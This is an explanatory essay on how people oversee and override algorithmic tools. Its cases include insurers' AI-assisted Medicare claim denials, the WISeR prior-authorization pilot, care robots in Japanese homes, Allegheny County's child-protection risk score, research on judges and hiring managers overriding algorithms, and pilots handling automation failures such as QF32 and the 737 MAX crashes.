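Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, although a physical therapist's notes still recorded weak and paralysed muscles. He stayed for about another year, until he died, at a cost of about $150,000, according to a lawsuit filed by his family and another in 2023 and summarised in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*. NaviHealth told CBS News in *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* that the AI program is only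 a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

Both accounts could be partly true. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it could be disciplined. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across patients, a case manager could extend one person's stay only by shortening somebody else's. Either way, a person could make every decision and still have almost no room to depart from the program's projections.

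The 90% error rate that the lawsuit attributes to nH Predict, which critics often quote, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and patients presumably appeal their strongest cases. Better data come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a federal inspector general's review of 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those.

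For every 1,000 requests, insurers refused 120. About 22 of those refusals were appealed, and about 21 were reversed. The insurers were wrong in about 17% of refusals if the 98 unchallenged ones were all correct, and in 95% if those were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Even 17% is a high error rate for decisions about people just out of hospital, though some reversals may reflect paperwork that arrived late. NaviHealth's reversal rate was 97%, but this doesn't measure nH Predict's accuracy, because the inspector general counted refusals to admit patients, while the lawsuit is about when to stop paying.

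The judge threw out several of the families' claims but let two contract claims continue, which concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate ordered the company to hand over documents on how it developed nH Predict, what its internal AI board knew and how it rewarded staff, but did not order it to hand over the source code (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) says the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. That date may slip, since in September the court extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others. The families do not yet have permission to sue on behalf of all affected policyholders.

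California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed clinician to deny, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary. The clinician must first consider the patient's own history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Software may still approve care by itself, which is sensible because a mistaken denial can leave a sick person without treatment, a worse outcome than money wasted on a mistaken approval. The law covers insurers that the state regulates. It does not cover Medicare Advantage, but federal rules set a similar requirement there.

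It is hard to ensure that a clinician who signs a denial has actually considered the case. Doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, according to ProPublica reporting cited by CBS News. At the pace alleged in a lawsuit against Cigna, about one claim a second, those decisions would have taken the doctors about 83 hours in total. California's law sets no minimum time per case. To check whether clinicians are really deciding, a regulator could ask how long they spend on each denial and how often they disagree with the software.

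### Medicare's pilot

Traditional Medicare rarely made doctors ask permission before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to review requests for 13 services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine, and a clinician must review each denial. Doctors can skip the request, but Medicare then reviews the claim before paying, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026).

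The clinicians who review denials work for the companies, which earn more when a denial stands. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when requests don't lead to a paid claim, but lose that payment if the patient wins on appeal. If appeals followed the pattern in the inspector general's figures for Medicare Advantage, a company would still keep its fee on about 83% of denials. Poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records.

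Most of the early problems were delays. Companies were supposed to answer within three days, but in February Medicare's administrators told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent ten hours on the road to get one injection (CBS News, 2026, *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*). Ohio's contractor warned before the launch that its software wasn't ready and said it would approve every request automatically until it was. That is a good fallback in principle, because paying for a few unnecessary injections does less harm than making patients wait in pain. But doctors in Ohio still complained of waiting for weeks, so the automatic approvals evidently didn't reach all of them.

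None of this shows how accurate the AI is. Parker Poe (2026), a law firm, points out that the government's action against the Washington contractor, Virtix, concerned its performance and not its AI tools. Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, but some of those denials may have been justified. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study in which use of the spinal injections fell by 15% relative to other states, and use of the other listed services fell by 19.5%. The study's lead author, Hannah Neprash, said the data couldn't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

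The pilot is still running in early December 2026. A House committee voted in June to cut off its funding, but that bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December. Medicare's administrators still plan to expand the programme, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, and a 2025 planning document listed cancer treatment and air ambulances among the possible additions. Those would be a much worse fit, because a three-week delay matters more for them than for most back pain.

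### Three robots in a Japanese care home

All these systems decide how much care a person gets. Japan has also tried to automate the care itself, partly because it expects a shortage of care workers. Its health ministry estimated in 2024 that it would need 2.72 million of them in 2040, about 570,000 more than it had in 2022. For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright spent time in a care home that was trying out three robots.

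Hug was a wheeled machine for lifting a resident out of bed or a chair. Staff gave it up within days. They had to fetch it from storage, push it from room to room and take it back afterwards, and it could lift only a few of the residents comfortably. Hug could be slow and still succeed, because its purpose was to spare carers' backs. But using it left carers less time for their other work that morning, and the benefit to their backs was years away.

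Paro, a furry robotic seal that moves and makes noises when someone strokes it, was more popular. Then one resident kept trying to pull off its fur, and another became so attached that she wouldn't eat or go to bed without it. Carers had to watch the seal and the residents together. Pepper, a child-sized humanoid, led exercises to music. Residents mostly joined in only when a carer stood beside it, copied its movements and repeated its instructions. Its small set of routines became boring after a few weeks.

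The robots added work because somebody had to move, clean, start, explain and supervise them. They also displaced other work. Wright observed that carers used to chat with residents while lifting them and invent their own afternoon activities, but with the robots they spent more of that time tending machines.

### Where robots have helped

Wright studied one home, and machines from about ten years ago. Trials elsewhere have found benefits. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) ran a trial of Paro with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Residents had sessions with Paro, sessions with the same seal switched off, or their usual care. Paro improved mood and agitation more than usual care did, but it did better than the switched-off seal only at keeping residents engaged. Much of its benefit may come from having something soft to hold.

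Pepper did better in a trial called CARESSES, published in 2021, than it did in Wright's care home. Residents of English and Japanese care homes could talk with a Pepper for up to 18 hours over two weeks. Their emotional wellbeing improved compared with residents who had no robot, although their loneliness did not change significantly. Only 33 people completed the study, and two weeks is too short to find out whether residents would have become bored with the robot.

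*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston, 2025) provides the best evidence on staffing, and it is more favourable still. The study followed Japanese homes over time and found that those that adopted robots employed more people and kept them longer, and that their carers shifted effort towards tasks that need a human touch. These homes also used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure sores. Well-run homes may be more likely to buy robots, which would explain part of this. An earlier paper by the same economists tried to address this by using differences in robot subsidies between prefectures, and also found that robots increased employment.

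These findings conflict with Wright's less than they appear to, because the link with employment was strongest for monitoring devices. A sensor in or near a bed can alert staff when a resident gets up. Nobody has to move it around, and residents don't have to learn to use it or take an interest in it. It replaces routine checks on sleeping residents and leaves the response to a carer, whereas Hug and Pepper needed a carer throughout.

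Engineers are still working on the harder physical tasks. In February 2025, Reuters reported a demonstration in Tokyo in which AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid robot from Waseda University, rolled a man onto his side, as a carer does to change a nappy or prevent bedsores. Its developers hoped to have it ready for care homes around 2030. Turning a frightened resident with brittle bones at night would be much harder than turning a cooperative volunteer, but the demonstration showed a kind of skill that Hug lacked altogether.

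### Do carers discover needs by caring?

Care ethics is a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on each other. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), Joan Tronto divided care into noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and seeing how the person responds. If the response shows that the carer misunderstood the need, the process starts again. Annemarie Mol's *The Logic of Care* (2008), based on a Dutch diabetes clinic, similarly describes good care as constant adjustment. If they are right, carers discover some needs only while giving care, so no assessment done beforehand can be complete.

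Some of the care in these cases fits that description well. Nobody would have predicted from a form that one resident would try to skin the seal and another would refuse dinner without it. Dobbs's aide had to settle her into a position she could bear for 11 hours, and only Dobbs could say whether the position was right.

Much of the rest was predictable. Dobbs needed help with getting up, washing and meals every day for years, and any competent assessor could have estimated how long that takes. A formula with correct code and enough hours to allocate might have served her well. Exercise was only partly predictable, since the movements were routine enough for a machine to lead but persuading a tired resident to lift her arms was not routine.

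The care-ethics argument also doesn't establish that the carer must be human. It requires a carer that is present, pays attention and can change course. The Pepper robot that Wright watched played recorded presentations and had little ability to do any of that. A current AI system could ask a resident whether she is comfortable, understand the answer and remember it the next night, so it would be a mistake to judge such a system by Pepper's record. In Arkansas, attentive human assessors were already in the room and could see what a client needed, but they no longer had the authority to act on it.

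Carers often discover unpredictable needs while doing predictable work. A carer lifting a resident may notice that the resident has lost weight, or hear that she slept badly. Since 2024 Japan has let some care homes that use monitoring technology employ 0.9 care workers for every three residents instead of one, if they show that quality hasn't suffered. For a home with 90 residents, that is 27 carers instead of 30. The results from Lee and colleagues suggest that technology can free carers for closer contact with residents, but the homes they studied had mostly added staff. In a home that uses sensors to cut three jobs, carers might have less of that contact.

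## Child-protection staff who overrode faulty risk scores

Child-protection hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a computer-generated risk score when someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect. Unlike the home-care assessors in Arkansas, they can override the computer. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores, which gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people catch a machine's mistakes in real cases.

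### How the hotline score works

A hotline worker listens to a report and decides whether to send an investigator to the family. The worker can look up hundreds of items about the people involved but would struggle to weigh them all consistently. In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which reduces such records to a score from 1 to 20. According to the Pulitzer Center, the tool uses birth, Medicaid, mental health, jail and probation records, among others.

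*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool calculates a risk score. One model estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The tool converts each estimate to a 20-step scale and shows the worker the highest number that any child in the report gets from either model. The models use the county's records, not the caller's account of what has just happened.

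If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool flags the case for "mandatory" investigation, but the worker can still drop it if a supervisor approves.

### What staff did with wrong scores

The risk scores were wrong because database queries sometimes returned zero when a family had a record. Like the false stock figures described earlier, these errors triggered no alert.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the score a worker had seen with the score the tool should have shown. The two were usually equal or close. The researchers left out cases that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation, since staff had no choice in those cases. That left 11,802 reports, with 27,575 records of individual children.

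Psychologists divide automation bias into omission errors, when people miss something because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors, when they act on a false alarm. The Allegheny staff avoided many omission errors. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that should have carried the flag about as often regardless of the score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

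Staff did less well with false alarms. They still investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. The 66% includes the mistaken flags, so the gap between mistaken and correct flags is somewhat larger than nine points. If a quarter of the flags were mistaken, for instance, staff would have investigated 69% of the correctly flagged cases.

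Some of those families would have been investigated anyway. Many probably had true scores just below the threshold, and staff investigated about 45% of cases overall. The flag still affected decisions. Among cases whose correct score called for a flag, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. The researchers couldn't recreate the fault for earlier cases, so nobody knows how many investigations the false flags caused.

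Staff may also have had good reason to treat scores that were wrongly low differently from scores that were wrongly high. A needless investigation frightens a family and uses up an investigator's day, but failing to investigate when it is needed can leave a child in danger. A careful worker who doubted a score might well override it if it was low but follow it if it was high.

### Correcting cases without finding the fault

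De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people in the loop can guard against faulty scores. The results support that, but they don't show that anyone recognised a score as faulty. A worker who heard a caller describe serious neglect, or read the family's history in the county's files, had reason to investigate regardless of the score. Many staff made the right decision by using information that the score lacked, without having to know that the score was wrong.

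Staff apparently didn't diagnose the fault in the scores. The screen showed a number with no explanation, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have spotted the fault if they had seen the inputs. But staff might also have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the files. Overrides can correct individual cases for months without exposing the fault, because an overridden flag looks the same whether the worker disagrees with the tool or the tool is broken. Recalculating a sample of scores from the original files, as Arkansas should have done, is a much better way to find this kind of error.

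The study is also limited because the corrected score is only the prediction the tool would have made with the right inputs, which may still be wrong about a child. Social workers' visits to the families that staff chose to investigate provide a partial check. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the social workers opened a case for services in more than half of those with underestimated scores and in 15% of the others. This supports the hotline workers' choices, but opening a case is also a professional judgement, and there is no such evidence for the children nobody visited.

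The recalculated scores drew on records that could change after the call, for example if the county later named a different adult as the suspected abuser. An investigation might then raise the "correct" score and make the original decision look wiser than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes had much less effect than the faulty queries. Their study also can't establish which features of the job helped, because it was retrospective. Giving hotline staff wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical.

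### Later evidence from Allegheny

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the county had followed the score automatically. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, they reran an earlier study after the county sent them better data. The table gives the share of children in discretionary cases whose families the county investigated, or would have investigated.

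| | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Stapleton and colleagues say that staff reduced the tool's racial disparity, which is true compared with the simulation. But the first two rows are nearly the same, so staff seem to have kept their existing pattern rather than adopting the tool's. That is a useful safeguard, but a more modest one than correcting the tool case by case.

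The comparison of accuracy reversed when the data changed. With the old data, the tool alone was right in 51.0% of cases and staff with the tool in 46.5%. With the new data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate, and they add that such comparisons score staff on outcomes they weren't trying to predict. MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports* recounts that an official evaluation published in 2019 also found mixed results, with the tool improving accuracy for children whose families the county investigated but possibly reducing it slightly for the others.

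*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which hotline workers had been told little about how the tool worked, thought it unreliable and made a game of learning its behaviour. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), which used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, suggests that such distance is common. It found that caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low scores. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said that the algorithm relied too much on the past and didn't know the context, and they rarely changed their decision. They may often have been correct, but they could give the same explanation when the score was right.

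The county still uses the tool, which Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes as supporting professional judgement. WESA (2023) reported in January that the US Justice Department had taken an interest in it, and that a lawyer had complained on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability trying to get his daughter back from foster care. Similar tools have spread to Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024).

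### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overriding a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

The formula isn't badly made. Few people in any data set on cinema visits will have broken a leg that day, so a statistician would have too few cases to estimate the effect. Anybody who knows what a plaster cast is can work out without data how it affects an evening's plans. There is a long tail of such facts, countless in number but each of them rare. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) similarly argues that judges may need the power to override a rule when its data contain errors or a case has unusual facts.

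Meehl thought that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. In 1989 he wrote with Robyn Dawes and David Faust that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong changes than right ones. A broken leg is an unusually good reason to depart from a formula, because the fact is certain and its effect nearly so. Most of what people notice is weaker evidence, such as a defendant seeming sullen or a job applicant seeming keen, yet the observer feels that the formula has missed something important.

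Invented figures show how easily this goes wrong. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right. Ten of its 100 errors involve a real broken leg, and a reviewer spots eight of them. The reviewer also sees a broken leg in 5% of the other 990 cases, where there isn't one, and reverses those predictions too. The formula was right in 900 of the 990, so this creates 45 errors and happens to fix 4.5. The total becomes

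100 − 8 + 45 − 4.5 = 132.5 errors

so the reviewer has made matters about a third worse, despite catching most of the real exceptions. To do any good, the reviewer would have to see false broken legs in fewer than about 1% of the ordinary cases. The better the formula is, the stricter this limit becomes.

The arithmetic gives all errors equal weight. If missing a real exception could kill somebody and acting on a false one wastes an hour, many more false ones are tolerable.

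### Judges and hiring managers

The best study of real overrides, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), looked at judges in a large city on the American east coast who decided whether defendants should wait for trial at home or in jail. A tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The data covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

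A judge who releases more people will see more of them arrested again, but that may reflect a preference for liberty rather than poor judgement. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved.

Some of those people were in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The defendants these judges released show roughly how the whole group would have behaved, and the researchers extrapolated from them.

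About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% beat it. For every 1,000 people released by the judges who did worse, an average of 24 more missed court or were arrested again than under the tool. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random choices.

The better and worse judges had similar years of experience and overrode the tool about equally often, for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. They seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, even though such a case tells a judge almost nothing about the next defendant.

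Ten per cent of the 62 judges is only about six people, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes the evidence about why they did better as suggestive. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise for a court to reliably identify its most skilled judges and let only them override the tool.

A study of employers suggests the same. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed 15 firms that introduced an online test rating applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. After testing began, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires. The typical worker stayed only 99 days, which was costly because the firms paid for weeks of training. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer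 than those rated red.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over one with a better rating (green was the best, then yellow, then red). Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. In the firms that measured output, those workers weren't more productive either, so managers don't seem to have accepted shorter stays in exchange for skill. The data didn't record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been second choices after a green applicant declined. The study also compares managers' overall records, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake.

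Overrides can be unfair as well as inaccurate. In Kentucky, judges ignored a tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, according to research cited in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). In Allegheny, by contrast, staff investigated Black and white children at more equal rates than the tool alone would have produced. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people are generally bad at judging when to depart from an algorithm's advice.

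### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, a person working with an AI system did better than a person alone, but roughly a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to gain when the person was the better of the two at the task and to lose when the AI was.

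A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine tends to make its decisions worse. But most experiments use ordinary cases, so their average results may not apply to rare ones. A person could lower accuracy on a thousand routine images and still notice an upside-down camera that the machine failed to detect.

The best evidence for combining human judgement with risk scores comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in a large Colorado county of a child-protection tool much like Allegheny's. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of 4,681 children, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home. The score left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard. It came with no recommendation, so staff could use it as they liked.

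Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. That difference alone is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.068), but the difference in a combined index of six signs of possible maltreatment is (p = 0.046). The teams chose better which families to investigate, without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. Investigators, who didn't see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the other group.

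Among children with the highest score, 20, those whom the teams left alone later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams worked without the tool, and about 0.1 above when they had it. Teams with the tool still left many of these children alone, but they picked the right ones more often. Staff also wrote about custody, siblings and recent changes more often in their notes when they had a score, so Grimon and Mills think the score spared them from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what was new.

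The trial shows that staff made better decisions with the score than without it, but it doesn't prove that staff with the score did better than the tool would have alone. The law forbade leaving decisions to the tool, so no group of children had decisions made that way. Grimon and Mills simulated that option under assumptions that favoured the tool and found that staff with scores did slightly better, but the difference was well within the range of chance. The trial also doesn't settle whether staff would still be needed with a better tool.

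### When overrides helped

Overrides were most useful when people had relevant information that the tool lacked. The Allegheny staff had the phone call and the original files, and the Colorado teams had the new allegation. The bail judges had much less. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, and rarely asked the defendant anything. But extra information helps only if it predicts the outcome, and an interview can easily seem more informative than it is. The hiring managers could read résumés and interview applicants, and still did worse the more often they overrode the test.

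This advantage may also shrink. The Colorado tool couldn't use the text of new reports, partly because staff didn't upload it to the state's servers. A current language model could read the report, compare it with the family's file and point out what had changed. Grimon and Mills suggest that giving a tool fewer inputs can help, because the limitation reminds staff that their own knowledge matters. That makes sense while the law requires a person to decide, but it would be a poor reason to withhold information from a tool that could use it better than the staff do.

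Checking a score against the files takes several minutes, and time pressure makes automation bias worse. In Colorado, the benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, including those that teams discussed for 15 minutes or more. This suggests that an agency short of staff should save its discussion time for complicated cases. Those cases take longer anyway, so the finding doesn't show that longer discussion caused the improvement.

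Staff also need real authority to disagree. In Allegheny, they dropped about a third of the flagged cases even though each one needed a supervisor's approval. But recommendations may still sway people who are formally free to reject them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases with and without a recommendation and finds that lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One plausible reason is that judges have an excuse for a release that goes wrong only if they followed the tool's advice.

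Practice is the hardest condition to judge. The Allegheny staff had learned to read a family's file before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would do as well. Years in the job can't fully explain who overrides well, since the better and worse bail judges had about the same experience. The county has used the tool for ten years, and many of today's staff have presumably never worked without it. The county could find out how well they manage by hiding the score for a random share of calls, as the Colorado trial did, and comparing their decisions with and without it.

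## Airline pilots and failures no checklist covers

The hotline staff in Allegheny County use their judgement on every call, but airline pilots get far less practice at the part of their job that passengers most depend on, because the aircraft flies itself for most of a trip and serious failures are rare. When something fails, pilots normally follow a checklist written by the manufacturer. Some failures fit no checklist, and accident investigators have recorded in detail how a few crews responded to them.

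### Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010 an Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board, according to *ATSB*, Centre for Aviation's early summary of the investigation. About four minutes after take-off, the pilots heard two bangs. Oil had leaked from a cracked pipe in one of the four engines and caught fire, according to *Findings* (2022), the investigators' conclusions as reposted by the US Federal Aviation Administration. A turbine disc then broke loose and burst. Its fragments tore into the left wing and belly and cut wires that served several systems and their backups.

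An A380's monitoring system, ECAM, detects failures and shows the crew a procedure for each, the most important first. This aircraft had lost one of its two hydraulic systems, the generators on two engines, automatic thrust control, some of its braking, and the slats on the front of the wings that help it fly slowly. New alerts kept arriving while the pilots were still dealing with earlier ones.

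The pilots held near the airport, worked through ECAM's procedures for about 50 minutes, and landed after completing the required actions, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). But they tried to understand each message before acting on it, and they rejected some of the advice.

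*Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) reviews this flight and four others for the FAA. Its authors worked at the Volpe Center, a US government transport laboratory. The main ECAM advice the crew rejected was to move fuel between tanks to balance the aircraft. They no longer trusted the fuel system. One of the pilots had walked into the cabin to look at the damage, and a passenger who also flew for Qantas had shown him a fuel leak on the tail camera's picture. Investigators found that moving the fuel stored in the tail would have sent about half of it into a damaged tank and out through the leak.

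The crew's doubts were sometimes mistaken. A warning about the second hydraulic system puzzled them because all the damage they knew of was on the other system's side of the aircraft, and they questioned whether ECAM's messages were valid. They followed the procedure anyway, and Airbus later determined that all the warnings were genuine. ECAM reliably identified the failures, but its procedures could be wrong for an aircraft with a hole in a fuel tank.

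The captain, Richard de Crespigny, wrote in his book *QF32* (2012) that he eventually stopped tracking what had failed and asked what still worked, as if he were building a simple Cessna from the remaining parts. Before the approach, he also tested how the aircraft responded to its controls, a check he had learned in the air force and that he says was in no Airbus manual.

The crew entered nine failed systems into the landing software to find out whether the runway was long enough. The software added a safety margin for each one and returned no result. When they entered the aircraft's actual weight, the software calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. The autopilot disconnected twice on the approach, and the captain flew the last 800 feet by hand. He landed an hour and 50 minutes after the engine burst, and nobody was hurt.

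This was a new combination of familiar events. Crews train for engine failures, but no checklist covered one that also disabled so many other systems. However, the weather was good, the aircraft remained controllable, and the pilots had enough fuel to take their time. The cockpit also held five pilots with over 72,000 flying hours between them, because one was assessing the captain and another was evaluating that assessor. Investigators thought the usual crew would probably have coped too, but might have taken longer.

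### Four other emergencies

The FAA chose the five accidents as good examples of how crews respond to malfunctions.

| Flight | What went wrong | Where | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 (2008) | False sensor data and a software flaw caused two sudden descents | Cruise | 12 serious injuries |
| US Airways 1549 (2009) | Birds disabled both engines | About 2,800 feet | 5 serious injuries |
| Qantas 32 (2010) | A burst engine damaged many systems | 7,000 feet | No injuries |
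| Lion Air 610 (2018) | False sensor data led software to push the nose down | Just after take-off | All 189 people died |
| Ethiopian 302 (2019) | False sensor data led the same software to push the nose down | Just after take-off | All 157 people died |

The crew of US Airways 1549 had about three and a half minutes between hitting the birds over New York and landing on the Hudson River. Airbus had written its checklist for losing both engines assuming the aircraft would be above 20,000 feet, so the pilots had time only for the first part. The captain started the auxiliary power unit from memory, long before that step in the checklist. That kept the electricity on, so the software that stops the pilot from stalling the aircraft kept working.

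Pilots in later simulations could reach a runway if they turned back immediately, but not after a 35-second delay for working out what had happened. Investigators therefore judged the river the best choice. A computer that could diagnose the failure and pick a runway within seconds might have done better, but it would have needed to detect that the engines could not be restarted, and the aircraft had no way to do that.

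In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, automation produced the emergency. A small vane on each side of the nose measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. On both flights, the left vane falsely indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. A program called MCAS, which Boeing had added to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, responded by pushing the nose down, and pushed it down again each time the pilots corrected it. MCAS worked as its designers intended, but it was using false data. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that in such cases the cockpit has to show pilots what the automation is doing and why.

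The Lion Air pilots had received no training on MCAS. They faced a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings while the first officer struggled to find the right checklist. The captain kept pulling the nose back up, then handed control to the first officer without explaining what he had been doing, and the first officer couldn't keep the nose up.

After that crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to cut the power to the motor that MCAS used. The Ethiopian pilots did cut it, but by then they were flying too fast to turn the backup wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American investigators thought the instructions had been clear, but the Ethiopian investigators disagreed.

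Designers had expected pilots to react quickly to such failures. FAA guidance for testing autopilot faults allows three seconds between a pilot recognising a fault and acting on it in climb, cruise or descent. In a 1997 simulator study that Chandra and colleagues describe, 25 pilots took an average of 10.5 seconds to respond to a runaway trim motor, and then another 35 seconds to pull the circuit breaker that stopped it. The comparison is loose because the 10.5 seconds include the time taken to notice the fault, and the pilots flew small aircraft. But those pilots had only one fault to deal with, while the MAX crews had several alarms going at once.

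Chandra and colleagues observe that the crews who saved their passengers had more experience than those who didn't, but they call such observations somewhat speculative. Experience may not explain the difference, because the experienced crews were also probably all native English speakers reading English manuals, and two of the three had faults that were easy to diagnose. Qantas 72 is the fairest comparison with the MAX accidents because it also involved false data about the angle of the aircraft. Its captain couldn't identify the cause either, but he noticed that the first officer's displays were working correctly and flew by those. He was also in steady cruise with plenty of height to lose, which the MAX crews never had.

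Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both vanes and to act only once for each event. That is a better remedy for this fault than relying on each crew to diagnose it in time, because it protects every MAX.

### What accident statistics leave out

Human error plays a part in up to 80% of aviation accidents, and some people cite this figure to argue for aircraft without pilots. In a 2019 NASA study, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues object that the figure comes only from flights that went wrong. Airlines and regulators investigate each accident at length but rarely record the failures that crews fix.

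They compare this with a story about the statistician Abraham Wald, who advised the American military on where to armour its aircraft in the Second World War. Officers wanted armour where returning planes had the most bullet holes. Wald told them to armour the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Aviation records have the opposite gap, since they cover losses well and safe returns badly, but reasoning from only one kind of outcome carries the same danger.

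The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. The captain noticed that the two pilots' displays disagreed, and the crew cut the power to the trim motor, which allowed them to complete the flight. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, the crew's entry in the maintenance log left out the stall warning and the trim motor cutoff, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew about either.

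The best available estimate of how often crews face malfunctions comes from trained observers who sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights. Chandra and colleagues report that malfunctions threatened the management of the flight path on 20% of those flights. Holbrook and colleagues cite the same figure from the same working group, but describe the malfunctions as "requiring flight crew intervention", which is a stronger claim because a malfunction can pose a threat without requiring the crew to intervene.

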